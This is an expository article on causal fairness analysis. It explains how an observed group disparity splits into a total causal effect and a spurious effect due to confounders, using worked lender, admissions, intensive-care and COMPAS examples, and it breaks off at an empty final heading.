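# The Spurious Effect in Causal Fairness: Separating Observed Disparity from Interventional Disparity

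## Group disparities and the causal models used to explain them

Causal fairness analysis, a field between statistics and machine learning, studies why outcomes differ between social groups. The spurious effect is the part of a difference that arises because group membership is correlated with other factors that affect the outcome, such as age or neighbourhood. The rest is caused by group membership itself. Separating the two parts requires a causal model, and a lender's loan book is a convenient example for building one.

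Suppose a lender approves 71% of the applicants in one group and 55% of those in another. Call group membership the protected attribute $X$, with value $x_1$ for the first group and $x_0$ for the second, and let $Y$ be the decision, with $y$ standing for approval. The observed disparity is

$$P(y \mid x_1) - P(y \mid x_0),$$

which the literature calls total variation, or TV. Here it is 16 points, and anyone with the lender's records can compute it. How the 16 points arose is another matter. Loan officers may treat the two groups differently. Or they may apply one income rule to everybody, in a labour market that pays the groups differently. It could also be that the first group is older on average and that this lender approves older applicants more often, whatever their group.

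Real lending data pose the same problem. In *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, García and Garriga (2026) examined more than 30 million US home-purchase applications from 2018 to 2024. Lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of White applicants. The gap shrank to 7.8 percentage points when they compared applicants with similar finances at the same lender, but the public file has no credit scores. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential data that included credit scores, and minority denial gaps of only 1 to 2 points remained.

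Adding controls shrinks the measured disparity, but doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the true effect of race. Unlike age, a credit score may be partly a result of group membership. Bhutta and colleagues accept that the differences in risk they control for stem at least partly from discrimination elsewhere, for instance in the labour market. Their estimate of 1 to 2 points measures only how differently lenders treat applicants with the same risk profile. Someone asking how much race matters for getting a mortgage at all would not want to hold the credit score fixed. The choice of which variables to hold fixed depends on how they affect one another, which the loan data don't record.

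### Structural causal models, diagrams and the do-operator

A structural causal model is an explicit guess about how the variables produce one another. It consists of one equation per variable, giving that variable's value from other variables in the model and from background factors outside it, plus a probability distribution over the background factors. With age as $Z$ and income as $W$, the lender's model is

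$$X \leftarrow f_X(U_X), \quad Z \leftarrow f_Z(U_Z), \quad W \leftarrow f_W(X, Z, U_W), \quad Y \leftarrow f_Y(X, Z, W, U_Y).$$

The arrows mean assignment, so the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, never the reverse. The $U$ terms stand for everything that affects an applicant but is left out of the model, such as a lucky job offer or the loan officer's mood. They are the model's only source of randomness, so once an applicant's $U$ values are fixed, the equations determine all the other variables.

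In practice nobody knows the functions, so Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, whose framework much of the later work follows, ask the analyst only for a causal diagram. The diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the second's equation. A two-headed arrow joins two variables whose background factors overlap or correlate. An arrow only allows for an influence, since $f_Y$ may take $X$ as an input and then ignore it. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption because it rules out a direct influence. For example, an analyst who omits the arrow from $X$ to $Z$ in the lender's diagram assumes that group membership does not change anyone's age.

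The do-operator $do(x)$ describes an intervention on such a model that replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other equations and the distribution of the background factors unchanged. In the diagram, this removes all arrows into $X$, including any two-headed ones. Variables downstream of $X$ can still change. Under $do(x_1)$, each applicant's income takes the value $f_W$ gives for a member of the first group, and the approval decision follows from that. Ages do not change, because $X$ is not in their equation.

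$P(y \mid do(x_1))$ is what the approval rate would be if everyone in the applicant pool, with its existing mix of ages, had the attribute value $x_1$. $P(y \mid x_1)$ is the approval rate among the people actually in the first group, with that group's mix of ages.

No one can assign people a race or a sex in this way, as Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge in a footnote, but they hold that the quantity is still well defined once a model is given. That seems right, but it moves some of the difficulty into the choice of model. If $X$ is a ticked box on an application form, an arrow from $X$ to income makes no sense, because ticking a box does not change anyone's pay. The arrow is very plausible if $X$ stands for a life lived as a member of the group, but then $do(x)$ refers to a much larger and vaguer change.

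### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow among twenty variables is hard to do and harder to defend. The standard fairness model is a template that asks for less. The analyst picks the attribute $X$ and the outcome $Y$, then sorts the other variables into two groups:

- Confounders, $Z$, which $X$ does not affect but which may vary together with it. In the lender's case this is age.
- Mediators, $W$, which $X$ may affect and which may in turn affect $Y$. In the lender's case this is income.

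Arrows run from $X$ to $W$ and $Y$, from $Z$ to $W$ and $Y$, and from $W$ to $Y$. The model does not have to specify how the variables within $Z$ or within $W$ relate to one another. A two-headed arrow between $X$ and $Z$ marks an association that the model leaves unexplained. One of the lender's groups is older than the other, perhaps because of past migration or different birth rates, but the analysis does not require knowing why. The template's strongest assumption is that there are no other two-headed arrows, which means that no hidden common cause links, for example, income and approval.

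Researchers must judge which variables are confounders and which are mediators, and they sometimes disagree. Plečko and Bareinboim give educational level as an example of a mediator. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, treat education as a confounder when they analyse the effect of gender on income in US census data, which assumes that gender has no influence on how much schooling people get. More data would not settle the disagreement, because the same joint distribution fits both causal diagrams. Plečko and Bareinboim's example of a confounder, zip code, is open to a similar objection when $X$ is race, since race can affect where people are able to live.

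Once the variables have their places, a disparity can travel from $X$ to $Y$ by three kinds of path. On the direct path, $X \to Y$, the lender reacts to group membership itself. The indirect path, $X \to W \to Y$, covers the case where membership affects income and income affects approval. The spurious path, $X \leftrightarrow Z \to Y$, is the odd one out, because nothing on it is an effect of $X$. Group and age go together, age affects approval, and so approval differs by group. (Age may also act through income, $X \leftrightarrow Z \to W \to Y$. That path is spurious too, even though it passes through a mediator.)

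The effects along these paths can have opposite signs, so a small overall disparity can be the sum of larger effects that partly cancel. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe et al., 2025) analyzes about a million admissions to Australian intensive care units, with ethnicity as $X$, in-hospital death as $Y$, age, sex and socioeconomic status as confounders, and chronic health, diagnosis and illness severity as mediators. Mortality was only 0.4 percentage points lower for non-Indigenous patients than for Indigenous patients, but the spurious path contributed +1.8 points, the indirect path −2.7 and the direct path +0.5. The spurious contribution is positive largely because non-Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years older, and older patients die more often. In data from a Boston hospital, mortality was 0.8 points higher for White patients than for African-American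 patients. This overall difference had the opposite sign from the Australian one, but the spurious (+1.1), indirect (−1.3) and direct (+1.0) contributions each had the same sign as in Australia.

A direct effect is the part of a disparity that the listed mediators and confounders do not account for, so the label "direct" reveals little about its cause. In that study, an Indigenous patient was slightly more likely to survive than a non-Indigenous patient who matched on every variable in the dataset. Plečko and colleagues doubt that this reflects biology or better treatment. They found that Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely to enter intensive care for a medical reason, and they suspect that poor access to primary care lets preventable conditions progress to the point of admission, which makes the admitted group less severely ill than the recorded data suggest.

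### The adjustment formula

The interventional distribution describes a world that nobody has observed, so it is not obvious that records from this one can reveal it. Under the standard fairness model they can, through the adjustment formula:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z).$$

It holds when $Z$ contains nothing that $X$ affects, when adjusting for $Z$ blocks every non-causal path between $X$ and $Y$, and when both groups occur at every value of $z$.

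The ordinary approval rate $P(y \mid x)$ is an average of the same terms $P(y \mid x, z)$, except that the weights are $P(z \mid x)$, the age mix of the group in question. The formula puts in the age mix of the whole population instead. Here is the lender again, with two groups of equal size and applicants split into younger and older:

| Group | Share younger | Share older | Approval, younger | Approval, older | Approval, whole group |
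|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 30% | 70% | 50% | 80% | 71% |
| $x_0$ | 70% | 30% | 46% | 76% | 55% |

Half of all applicants are older, so the formula gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65% for $P(y \mid do(x_1))$ and 0.5 × 46% + 0.5 × 76% = 61% for $P(y \mid do(x_0))$. The total effect of group membership is the difference between these, 4 points. The other 12 points of the observed disparity are the spurious effect, which here comes from the difference in age.

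The calculation deliberately does not adjust for income, so the 4 points include any effect of membership on approval through income. Comparing applicants of the same age and income would have removed this indirect path, and the result would no longer have been a total effect. This is why the mortgage studies' residual gaps are hard to interpret as "the effect of race".

### Two models of admissions at Berkeley

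Plečko and Bareinboim's main illustration of how little the observed disparity reveals is a stylised version of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Across the six largest departments, about 44% of the men who applied got in and about 30% of the women, a difference of 14 points. Imagine, they suggest, that rejected applicants take the university to court over this number. Let $X$ be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let $D$ be the department an applicant chooses, 1 for the sciences and 0 for arts and humanities. In the model that Plečko and Bareinboim stipulate as the truth,

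$$D \leftarrow \text{Bernoulli}(0.5 + 0.2X), \qquad Y \leftarrow \text{Bernoulli}(0.1 + 0.7D),$$

where Bernoulli($p$) is a coin that lands on 1 with probability $p$. Admission takes no account of gender. The sciences admit 80% of applicants and the humanities 10%; 70% of men apply to the sciences but only 50% of women. Men's overall admission rate is then 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 59%, women's is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 45%, and the disparity is 14 points.

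The applicants' hired experts propose a rival model. Department choice works as before, but the admission equation becomes

$$Y \leftarrow \text{Bernoulli}(0.1 + 0.14X).$$

Now department has no effect on admission, and the university favours men directly. It admits 24% of men and 10% of women, so the disparity is again 14 points. In general, if gender enters the admission equation with coefficient $\alpha$, department with coefficient $\beta$, and gender shifts department choice by $\lambda$, the disparity is $\alpha + \lambda\beta$. Many combinations of these values give 0.14, so a court that saw only the total could not tell whether the university ignores gender or decides on gender alone.

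The two models in the example agree on the disparity, but an analyst with the department column could tell them apart. Their overall admission rates differ, and although changing the 0.1 in the rival equation to 0.45 would remove that difference, admission would still depend heavily on department in one model and not at all in the other. In the real Berkeley data, four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. This fits the department explanation far better than outright favouritism towards men, at least if no hidden factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in. Extra columns stop helping when two diagrams imply the same data, as in the education question above.

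Neither Berkeley model has a spurious disparity. $Z$ is empty, so gender is associated only with variables it affects. Admission rates are therefore the same whether we observe $X$ or set it, and the total effect is 14 points in both models. We can isolate a spurious effect by comparing observed and interventional rates, as in the lender's table, but separating the direct effect from the indirect one requires breaking down the total effect further.

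### Human decisions and model outputs

In all these examples $Y$ was a past decision or event, but it can also be a model's output. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, distinguish detecting bias in existing outcomes or decisions from constructing a fair predictor, whose output they write $\hat{Y}$. They then adapt the standard fairness model to language models. A language model may generate an applicant's education, employment and salary from one prompt, and each answer can act as a mediator for the next.

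The causal diagram depends on which outcome is chosen as $Y$. An American mortgage application has two possible outcomes, an automated underwriting system's recommendation and the lender's later decision. The government systems are not allowed to use race, or stand-ins for it such as the neighbourhood, so when $Y$ is the recommendation, the diagram has no direct arrow from race to $Y$. Bhutta and colleagues still found that these systems recommend approval less often for minority applicants, a disparity that has to come through mediators or confounders. When $Y$ is the lender's decision, the diagram includes the direct arrow, because lenders do not always follow the recommendation.

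## The spurious effect as a gap between observing and intervening

In the loan example with two age groups, the 12 spurious points were the observed disparity minus the total effect, which is how Berarducci and colleagues define the spurious effect. This definition is correct but doesn't show where the 12 points come from, which is easier to see by looking at one group at a time.

For a single attribute value $x$, the gap at $x$ is

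$$P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid do(x)).$$

In the age example, the lender approved 71% of the first group and would have approved 65% of all applicants had they all belonged to that group, so the gap at $x_1$ was +6 percentage points. For the second group, the rates were 55% and 61%, a gap of −6 points. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, call this gap the experimental spurious effect (Exp-SE).

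The attribute has the same value in both terms. Whatever group membership does to an applicant, directly or through income, it therefore does in both, and the only remaining difference is which people the rate covers. A formula from Plečko and Bareinboim's earlier *Causal Fairness Analysis* shows this well. Let $u$ stand for all of a person's background factors, and let $y_x(u)$ be 1 if that person would get the outcome with attribute value $x$ and 0 if not. Then

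$$\text{gap at } x = \sum_u y_x(u)\,[P(u \mid x) - P(u)], \qquad \text{total effect} = \sum_u [y_{x_1}(u) - y_{x_0}(u)]\,P(u).$$

The gap compares different populations while keeping each person's response the same, whereas the total effect compares different responses in the same population. The underlying idea, which Plečko and Bareinboim trace to the statistician Karl Pearson in the 1890s, is that comparing different kinds of people can produce an association without any causation.

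### Adding the gaps to the total effect

The spurious effect is the gap at $x_1$ minus the gap at $x_0$:

$$SE = [P(y \mid x_1) - P(y \mid do(x_1))] - [P(y \mid x_0) - P(y \mid do(x_0))].$$

In the age example this is 6 − (−6) = 12 points, the same as the remainder. The two definitions always agree. To see why, write $r_1$ and $r_0$ for the two groups' observed rates, and $r_1^{do}$ and $r_0^{do}$ for the matching interventional rates. Adding and subtracting both interventional rates leaves the observed disparity unchanged:

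$$r_1 - r_0 = (r_1 - r_1^{do}) + (r_1^{do} - r_0^{do}) + (r_0^{do} - r_0).$$

The first bracket on the right is the gap at $x_1$, the second is the total effect, and the third is the gap at $x_0$ with its sign reversed. The observed disparity is therefore the sum of the total effect and the spurious effect. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) give the same proof.

The proof requires no causal assumptions. It would work with any two numbers in place of $P(y \mid do(x_1))$ and $P(y \mid do(x_0))$, since they cancel. So the fact that the total and spurious effects add up to the observed disparity doesn't show that the analysis is correct. If an analyst mistakes a mediator for a confounder and gets the total effect wrong by 5 points, the spurious effect will be wrong by 5 points in the other direction, and the sum will be unchanged.

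Berarducci and colleagues provide an example, perhaps without meaning to. They ask how much more often women than men have a low income in US census data. In a first analysis, with education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, the direct effect alone accounts for about 16 of roughly 19 points. In a second, the confounders are native country and "relationship", a person's role in the household, and the mediators are working hours and occupation. Now the total effect is 0.5 points and the spurious effect 16.8, out of 17.4, and almost all of the spurious effect comes from relationship. They conclude that there is no substantial discrimination. (The observed disparity should not depend on the choice of confounders at all. It probably moves from 19 to 17 points because their software computes it from a fitted model.)

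Both analyses address the same question using the same dataset, but their answers are nearly opposite. The difference depends entirely on whether gender can affect someone's role in a household. Another example in the same paper, with race as the attribute, treats relationship as a mediator. It is hard to see why race could influence a person's household role while gender could not.

### The two ingredients of a gap

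Under the standard fairness model, the observed and interventional rates average the same terms and differ only in their weights, $P(z \mid x)$ and $P(z)$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\text{gap at } x = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,[P(z \mid x) - P(z)].$$

The bracket measures how much the group's mix of confounders differs from the population's. If the groups have the same mix of ages and neighbourhoods, every bracket is zero and so is the gap. The other factor, $P(y \mid x, z)$, shows how the outcome varies with the confounder within the group. If it doesn't vary, it comes out of the sum as a constant, and the brackets add up to zero because both sets of weights total 1. A gap can therefore exist only if the attribute is linked to $Z$ and $Z$ influences the outcome.

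Mediators don't appear in the formula, but the gap still includes a confounder's influence through them, because $P(y \mid x, z)$ averages over the incomes of people with a given attribute value and neighbourhood.

We can also read the formula without imagining a change to anyone's group. Suppose that 60% of all applicants live in a good neighbourhood and 80% of those in the first group do. When we learn that an applicant belongs to the first group, we would normally raise our estimate of the chance that they live in a good neighbourhood from 60% to 80%, and raise their estimated chance of approval accordingly. Now suppose we use group membership to predict approval but keep the neighbourhood estimate at 60%. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) show that this procedure, which they call partial abduction and prediction, gives the interventional rate. The gap at $x$ is then the part of our prediction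 that rests on what we learn about the confounders from group membership.

### A lender and two neighbourhoods

The neighbourhood figures come from a second made-up lender, whose numbers are simple enough to follow all the way through. Of its applicants, 60% belong to group $x_1$ and 40% to group $x_0$. Let $Z = 1$ stand for a good neighbourhood, where 80% of the first group and 30% of the second live. The lender approves an application with probability

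$$0.2 + 0.1X + 0.5Z,$$

where $X$ is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. The example stipulates that group membership does not affect where people live, so neighbourhood is a confounder.

| Group | Share of applicants | Living in a good neighbourhood | Approval, good neighbourhood | Approval, other neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 60% | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| $x_0$ | 40% | 30% | 70% | 20% |

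The observed approval rates use each group's own mix of neighbourhoods:

- $P(y \mid x_1)$ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70
- $P(y \mid x_0)$ = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35

For the interventional rates we need the mix in the whole pool. The share in good neighbourhoods is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, so

- $P(y \mid do(x_1))$ = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60
- $P(y \mid do(x_0))$ = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

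Putting the four rates together gives both gaps, and the bottom row contains the whole decomposition:

| | Observed | Interventional | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| $x_0$ | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| Difference | 0.35 (observed disparity) | 0.10 (total effect) | 0.25 (spurious effect) |

The sum over $z$ gives the same gaps without requiring the interventional rates. For $x_1$, the sum is 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.6) + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.4) = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10, and for $x_0$, it is 0.7 × (0.3 − 0.6) + 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = −0.21 + 0.06 = −0.15.

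Of the 35 points between the groups, 10 come from the lender's preference for the first group and 25 from neighbourhood. Living in a good neighbourhood raises the chance of approval by 50 points, and the share of people living in one differs by 50 points between the groups. Because the approval rule adds its terms, the spurious effect is the product of these two numbers, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the lender gave neighbourhood a weight of only 0.1, the spurious effect would fall to 5 points. If the lender instead dropped the $0.1X$ term and ignored group membership, the total effect would be zero, but the spurious effect and the observed disparity would both be 25 points.

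### How group sizes enter

The gaps in this example have different sizes, 10 and 15 points, although the same difference in neighbourhoods lies behind both. The reason is that each group is part of the population with which the gap compares it. The first group makes up 60% of the pool, so the pool resembles it more closely. With two groups, $P(z)$ is a weighted average of $P(z \mid x_1)$ and $P(z \mid x_0)$, and substituting this into the formula gives

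$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gap at } x_1 &= P(x_0) \sum_z P(y \mid x_1, z)\,[P(z \mid x_1) - P(z \mid x_0)], \\
\text{gap at } x_0 &= -P(x_1) \sum_z P(y \mid x_0, z)\,[P(z \mid x_1) - P(z \mid x_0)].
\end{aligned}
$$

For the lender, both sums equal 0.25, and multiplying by 0.4 and −0.6 gives gaps of 10 and −15 percentage points. If the first group made up 99% of applicants, its gap would be a quarter of a point and the other group's almost −25 points. Anyone who looked only at the majority would see almost no gap. The difference between the gaps would still be 25 points, which is a good reason to use it as the measure.

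This lender's spurious effect does not depend on group sizes because neighbourhood matters equally to both groups. Suppose instead that a good neighbourhood raises approval by 50 points in the first group (from 30% to 80%) but by only 30 points in the second (from 20% to 50%). The observed disparity is now 41 points, whatever the group sizes. If the first group makes up 60% of applicants, the total effect is 22 points and the spurious effect is 19. If it makes up 20%, the total effect is 18 points and the spurious effect is 23. Comparing spurious effects across places or years therefore calls for some care. Two branches of one bank could apply the same rule, have the same mix of neighbourhoods within each group, and show the same disparity, yet have different spurious effects because the groups make up different shares of their applicants.

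Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) estimate a single gap for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool used by courts in Broward County, Florida. The outcome is the tool's prediction that someone is at high risk of reoffending within two years, and the confounders are sex and age. The gap for White defendants is −2.6 points (95% confidence interval ±0.4 points), which means they get a high-risk prediction less often than the whole pool of defendants would if all of them were White. The decomposition subtracts this gap, so it adds 2.6 points to the observed disparity between non-White and White defendants. The full spurious effect also includes the gap for non-White defendants, which Plečko and Bareinboim do not report.

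### Conflicting signs and names

The 2022 preprint of *Causal Fairness Analysis* defines Exp-SE with the opposite sign, as $P(y \mid do(x)) - P(y \mid x)$. Under that convention, the lender's values are −0.10 for the first group ($x_1$) and +0.15 for the second ($x_0$), and the decomposition adds the value at $x_0$ minus the value at $x_1$, which is again 0.25. Either convention works if used consistently, but putting the 2023 gaps into the 2022 formula would give a total disparity of 0.10 + (−0.15 − 0.10) = −0.15 instead of the actual +0.35. Checking the sum against the observed disparity would reveal this mistake, though it can't reveal a wrong causal diagram.

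The name is ambiguous too. In both papers by Plečko and Bareinboim, Exp-SE refers to a single group's gap. *Fair Clustering* (Bayer, Plečko and colleagues, 2023) uses it for both the gap and the difference between two gaps, and only the subscripts distinguish them. A reported "Exp-SE of 0.10" could be the lender's gap at $x_1$ or another lender's entire spurious effect. Okanović and colleagues use "spurious effect" for the counterfactual version, which compares the two observed groups after giving both the same attribute value.

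### The zero-bias condition

Researchers in causal inference used the gap long before anyone applied it to fairness, but they mostly cared about whether it was zero. The equation

$$P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid do(x)) = 0$$

is the zero-bias condition, which Plečko and Bareinboim credit to Judea Pearl's book *Causality* and to later work by Bareinboim and others. When it fails, $X$ and $Y$ are confounded, and the observed rates are a poor guide to what an intervention would do. Pearl and Paz (2012), in *Confounding Equivalence in Causal Inference*, discuss the standard remedy, the back-door test, which uses a causal diagram to pick a set of variables such that adjusting for them leaves no bias.

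Checking the zero-bias condition directly requires the interventional rate, and someone who already knows that rate has little need for the check. *Empirically assessing the plausibility of unconfoundedness in observational studies* (2024) reviews Pearl's objections to the shortcut of testing, one variable at a time, whether each is associated with both $X$ and $Y$. One objection is that two variables can confound jointly even when neither alone is associated with both $X$ and $Y$.

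Checking confounders one at a time can miss a spurious effect. Suppose half of each group lives in each of two towns, and half of each group works in each town. In the first group, 80% of people work in the town where they live, compared with 40% in the second. A lender who prefers short commutes approves 70% of applicants who work in their home town and 40% of the rest. Home town and town of work are each independent of group, yet the approval rate is 64% for the first group and 52% for the second, and the entire 12-point gap is spurious. In the formula for the gap, $z$ must therefore stand for the full combination of confounders.

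In medicine, the same subtraction is called confounding bias. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an observational contrast, the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients, minus a causal contrast, the average effect of the treatment. If the observational contrast is unadjusted, this is the formula for the spurious effect, with treatment replacing the protected attribute. The paper's example is a cancer drug that improves survival but that doctors tend to give to patients with more advanced disease. Suppose the drug raises survival by 10 points, but without it the treated patients would have done 12 points worse than the untreated ones. The drug then appears to lower survival by 2 points.

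A medical researcher wants to remove those 12 points to isolate the causal effect, but a fairness analyst may want to report the corresponding points because they are part of a disparity that people live with. Plečko and Bareinboim's main argument in the 2023 paper is that the size of the gap is often interesting in its own right, and not only in fairness. For example, intensive care patients with more body fat survive more often, a pattern known as the obesity paradox. The evidence they cite suggests that this association isn't causal. If so, the total effect is close to zero, the spurious effect is nearly the whole association, and the paradox has to be explained by confounders.

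### Why a treatment effect has no spurious part

Drug trials report direct and indirect effects but never a spurious one, for reasons that Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Path-specific harm decomposition*. They study the fraction of people whom a treatment leaves worse off, and they separate harm that comes through a mediator, such as a drug's side effects, from harm that does not. They include no term for confounding because their measure compares each person's outcomes with and without the treatment, and the person's age and prior health are the same in both cases. The intervention also removes the arrows into the treatment, so a patient characteristic that makes doctors more likely to prescribe the drug is not a path by which the drug affects the patient. They write that a spurious component would require changing the causal contrast.

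The total effect of a protected attribute has no spurious part for the same reason. The spurious effect belongs to the observed disparity, which compares different people. The medical counterpart of that disparity is the raw comparison of treated and untreated patients, which does contain a spurious part, the confounding bias described by Brockschmidt and colleagues. An effect leaves out only the difference between the people who happened to get the treatment and those who did not.

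One of the datasets that Yan and colleagues use comes from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered housing vouchers to low-income families. Randomisation made the families with and without an offer alike on average at the start, so the observed rates match the interventional ones apart from sampling error. Their mediator is neighbourhood poverty, because the voucher can change where a family lives. Neighbourhood was a confounder in the lender example above, because a variable's role depends on the attribute or treatment under study.

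### "Spurious correlation" in machine learning

Machine learning researchers use the word "spurious" differently. They usually call a correlation spurious when a model relies on a feature that helps it predict the right label in the training data but has no real bearing on that label. The stock example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them and fails when a cow stands on a beach. *Entangled by Design* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, splits the signal in even a single input variable into a causal part and a spurious part.

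In the lender example, neighbourhood differs from the grass because it has a strong causal influence on approval. It is part of the lender's rule, and its influence would persist if the mix of applicants changed. The spurious association is between group membership and approval. A model can therefore have a large spurious effect without relying on any spurious correlation in the machine learning sense, if it uses a feature that influences the outcome and is more common in one group. Calling the effect "spurious" does not make the disparity illusory. Neighbourhood accounts for much of the disparity, but per 1,000 applicants, the lender still refuses 260 of the 400 people in the second group.

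Some papers use both vocabularies. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in deep learning, borrows the split of total variation into direct, indirect and spurious components, but it traces the effect of the true label on the model's prediction. A spurious component here is an association between label and prediction that runs through a confounder, such as the background of a photograph. It can be large even in a dataset that records no protected attribute.

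## What equal gaps in the two groups guarantee

A spurious effect of zero means that the gap at $x_1$ equals the gap at $x_0$. For a lender or a model, this requires that cutting the attribute's link to the confounders change the outcome rate by the same amount in both groups. Confounders are proxies for the attribute because they carry information about it. Income is also a proxy for group, but the intervention leaves that link intact because it runs from $X$ to income.

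The intervention in this requirement cuts the link between group and neighbourhood but leaves the lender's rule unchanged, so neighbourhood keeps the same weight. It is as if people moved house until both groups had the same mix of neighbourhoods, while the loan officers kept applying the same rule. The lender with two neighbourhoods fails the requirement because the first group's approval rate would drop by 10 points and the second group's would rise by 15. The lender could pass by dropping neighbourhood from its rule, but that would change the model, which the intervention does not do.

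If the cut moves both rates by the same amount, the distance between them stays the same. After the cut, that distance is the total effect, so equal gaps mean that the observed disparity equals the total effect. In this sense, the whole disparity is causal. Berarducci and colleagues make the stronger claim that a zero spurious effect makes the relation between attribute and outcome "purely causal". This is false in general, because both observed rates can differ from the interventional rates by the same nonzero amount.

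### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

- No confounding path connects the attribute and the outcome.
- Each gap is zero.
- The two gaps are equal.
- The observed disparity is zero.

We can check the observed disparity from raw records alone, but whether a confounding path exists depends on the equations that generate the data. Plečko and Bareinboim define the structural spurious criterion to indicate whether there is such a path. It equals 1 if some background factor in the attribute's equation also reaches the outcome by a route that avoids the attribute, as when an old pattern of migration shaped both the make-up of the groups and where people live. It also equals 1 if the attribute and the outcome still share an ancestor in the causal diagram after we delete the arrows that leave the attribute. Otherwise, it equals 0.

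The deletion matters when a diagram includes, for example, the race of an applicant's mother, which influences the applicant's race and has no other bearing on the loan. The mother's race is an ancestor of both the applicant's race and approval, but only because the applicant's race may itself affect approval, so it does not confound the two. Plečko and Bareinboim left out the deletion in their 2022 preprint, and under that wording the mother's race would count as a spurious path.

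If there is no confounding path, group membership and its consequences are the only differences between a group's members and the rest of the population that affect the outcome. Observing $x$ and setting $x$ then give the same rate, so both gaps are zero and therefore equal. However, equal gaps need not be zero, and zero gaps can occur even with a confounding path, as the examples below show. The observed disparity can be zero or nonzero whether or not the gaps are equal.

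### One binary confounder

With a single two-valued confounder we can work out exactly when the gaps are equal. Let $p = P(x_1)$ be the first group's share of the population, and let

$$d = P(Z{=}1 \mid x_1) - P(Z{=}1 \mid x_0)$$

be the group difference in the confounder. Let $b_1$ be the confounder's influence in the first group, $P(y \mid x_1, Z{=}1) - P(y \mid x_1, Z{=}0)$, and let $b_0$ be its influence in the second.

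We saw earlier that the gap at $x_1$ is the second group's share of the population times $\sum_z P(y \mid x_1, z)[P(z \mid x_1) - P(z \mid x_0)]$. The bracket is $d$ for $Z=1$ and $-d$ for $Z=0$, because a group with more of its members in one neighbourhood has fewer in the other. The sum is then $d\,b_1$. The same step for the second group gives

$$\text{gap at } x_1 = (1-p)\,d\,b_1, \qquad \text{gap at } x_0 = -p\,d\,b_0,$$

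and subtracting one from the other gives

$$SE = d\,[(1-p)\,b_1 + p\,b_0].$$

Suppose first that the confounder matters equally to both groups, so $b_1 = b_0 = b$. The gaps are $(1-p)db$ and $-pdb$, which have opposite signs, so they can be equal only if both are zero. For a rule like this, equal gaps therefore guarantee that each gap is zero, even though the requirement itself would allow both rates to move by the same amount.

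The same is true with any number of confounders if the approval rule is a sum of one term for group and another for the confounders. Giving both groups the overall mix of neighbourhoods then changes their contributions to the overall approval rate by equal and opposite amounts. In the lender example, 60% of applicants lose 10 points and 40% gain 15, so each change moves the overall rate by 6 points. With one binary confounder, its influence doesn't have to be exactly equal in the two groups. The gaps stay on opposite sides of zero if $b_1$ and $b_0$ have the same sign, as they do in a logistic regression without an interaction between group and neighbourhood, though their sizes usually differ.

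The gaps are equal but not zero only if $(1-p)b_1 = -p\,b_0$. This means the confounder helps one group and hurts the other, in proportions that match the group sizes.

### A lender that rewards staying in one's own district

Such a rule is easy to write down. A town has two equally large groups and two districts, north ($Z=1$) and south ($Z=0$). The north is home to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The lender approves members of the first group with probability $0.3 + 0.4Z$ and members of the second with probability $0.7 - 0.4Z$. It thus approves 70% of people who live where their own group is the majority and 30% of those who live where it is the minority.

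| | North | South | Observed rate | Rate with equal mixes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 70% | 30% | 62% | 50% | +12 |
| $x_0$ | 30% | 70% | 62% | 50% | +12 |

Half of the town lives in each district, so if each group had the same district mix as the town, both approval rates would be 50%. Cutting the link between group and district lowers both rates by 12 points, so the lender meets the requirement. Its spurious effect, total effect and observed disparity are all zero. Yet every applicant's chances depend heavily on district, and the lender is in effect penalising people for living outside their group's part of town.

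The observed rates are confounded, so it would be a mistake to read the zero as "purely causal". Each observed rate is 12 points above the rate that would follow from an intervention, and these equal errors cancel when we take the difference. The total effect also combines effects that offset each other, since belonging to the first group raises the chance of approval by 40 points in the north and lowers it by 40 points in the south.

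Plečko and Bareinboim use an example with the same structure to make a point about direct effects. A startup adds 20 percentage points to the hiring chances of younger men and older women, and a PhD adds about 17 points for any applicant. Male applicants tend to be older than female applicants. Averaged over all applicants, the direct effect of gender is zero, even though the company discriminates against younger women and older men. The gaps also happen to be equal, since the startup hires both men and women at a rate slightly under 2 points lower than it would if the two groups had the same mix of ages.

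Their remedy for the direct effect is to calculate it within an age group. Among younger applicants, it comes out at the full 20 points. This doesn't work for the spurious effect. People with the same value of every confounder have no difference in confounders to measure, so under the standard fairness model the spurious effect among them is always zero. The district lender would look free of spurious effects within the north and within the south, just as it does overall. Reporting the two gaps separately, instead of only their difference, does reveal the problem.

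### What a disparity of zero leaves open

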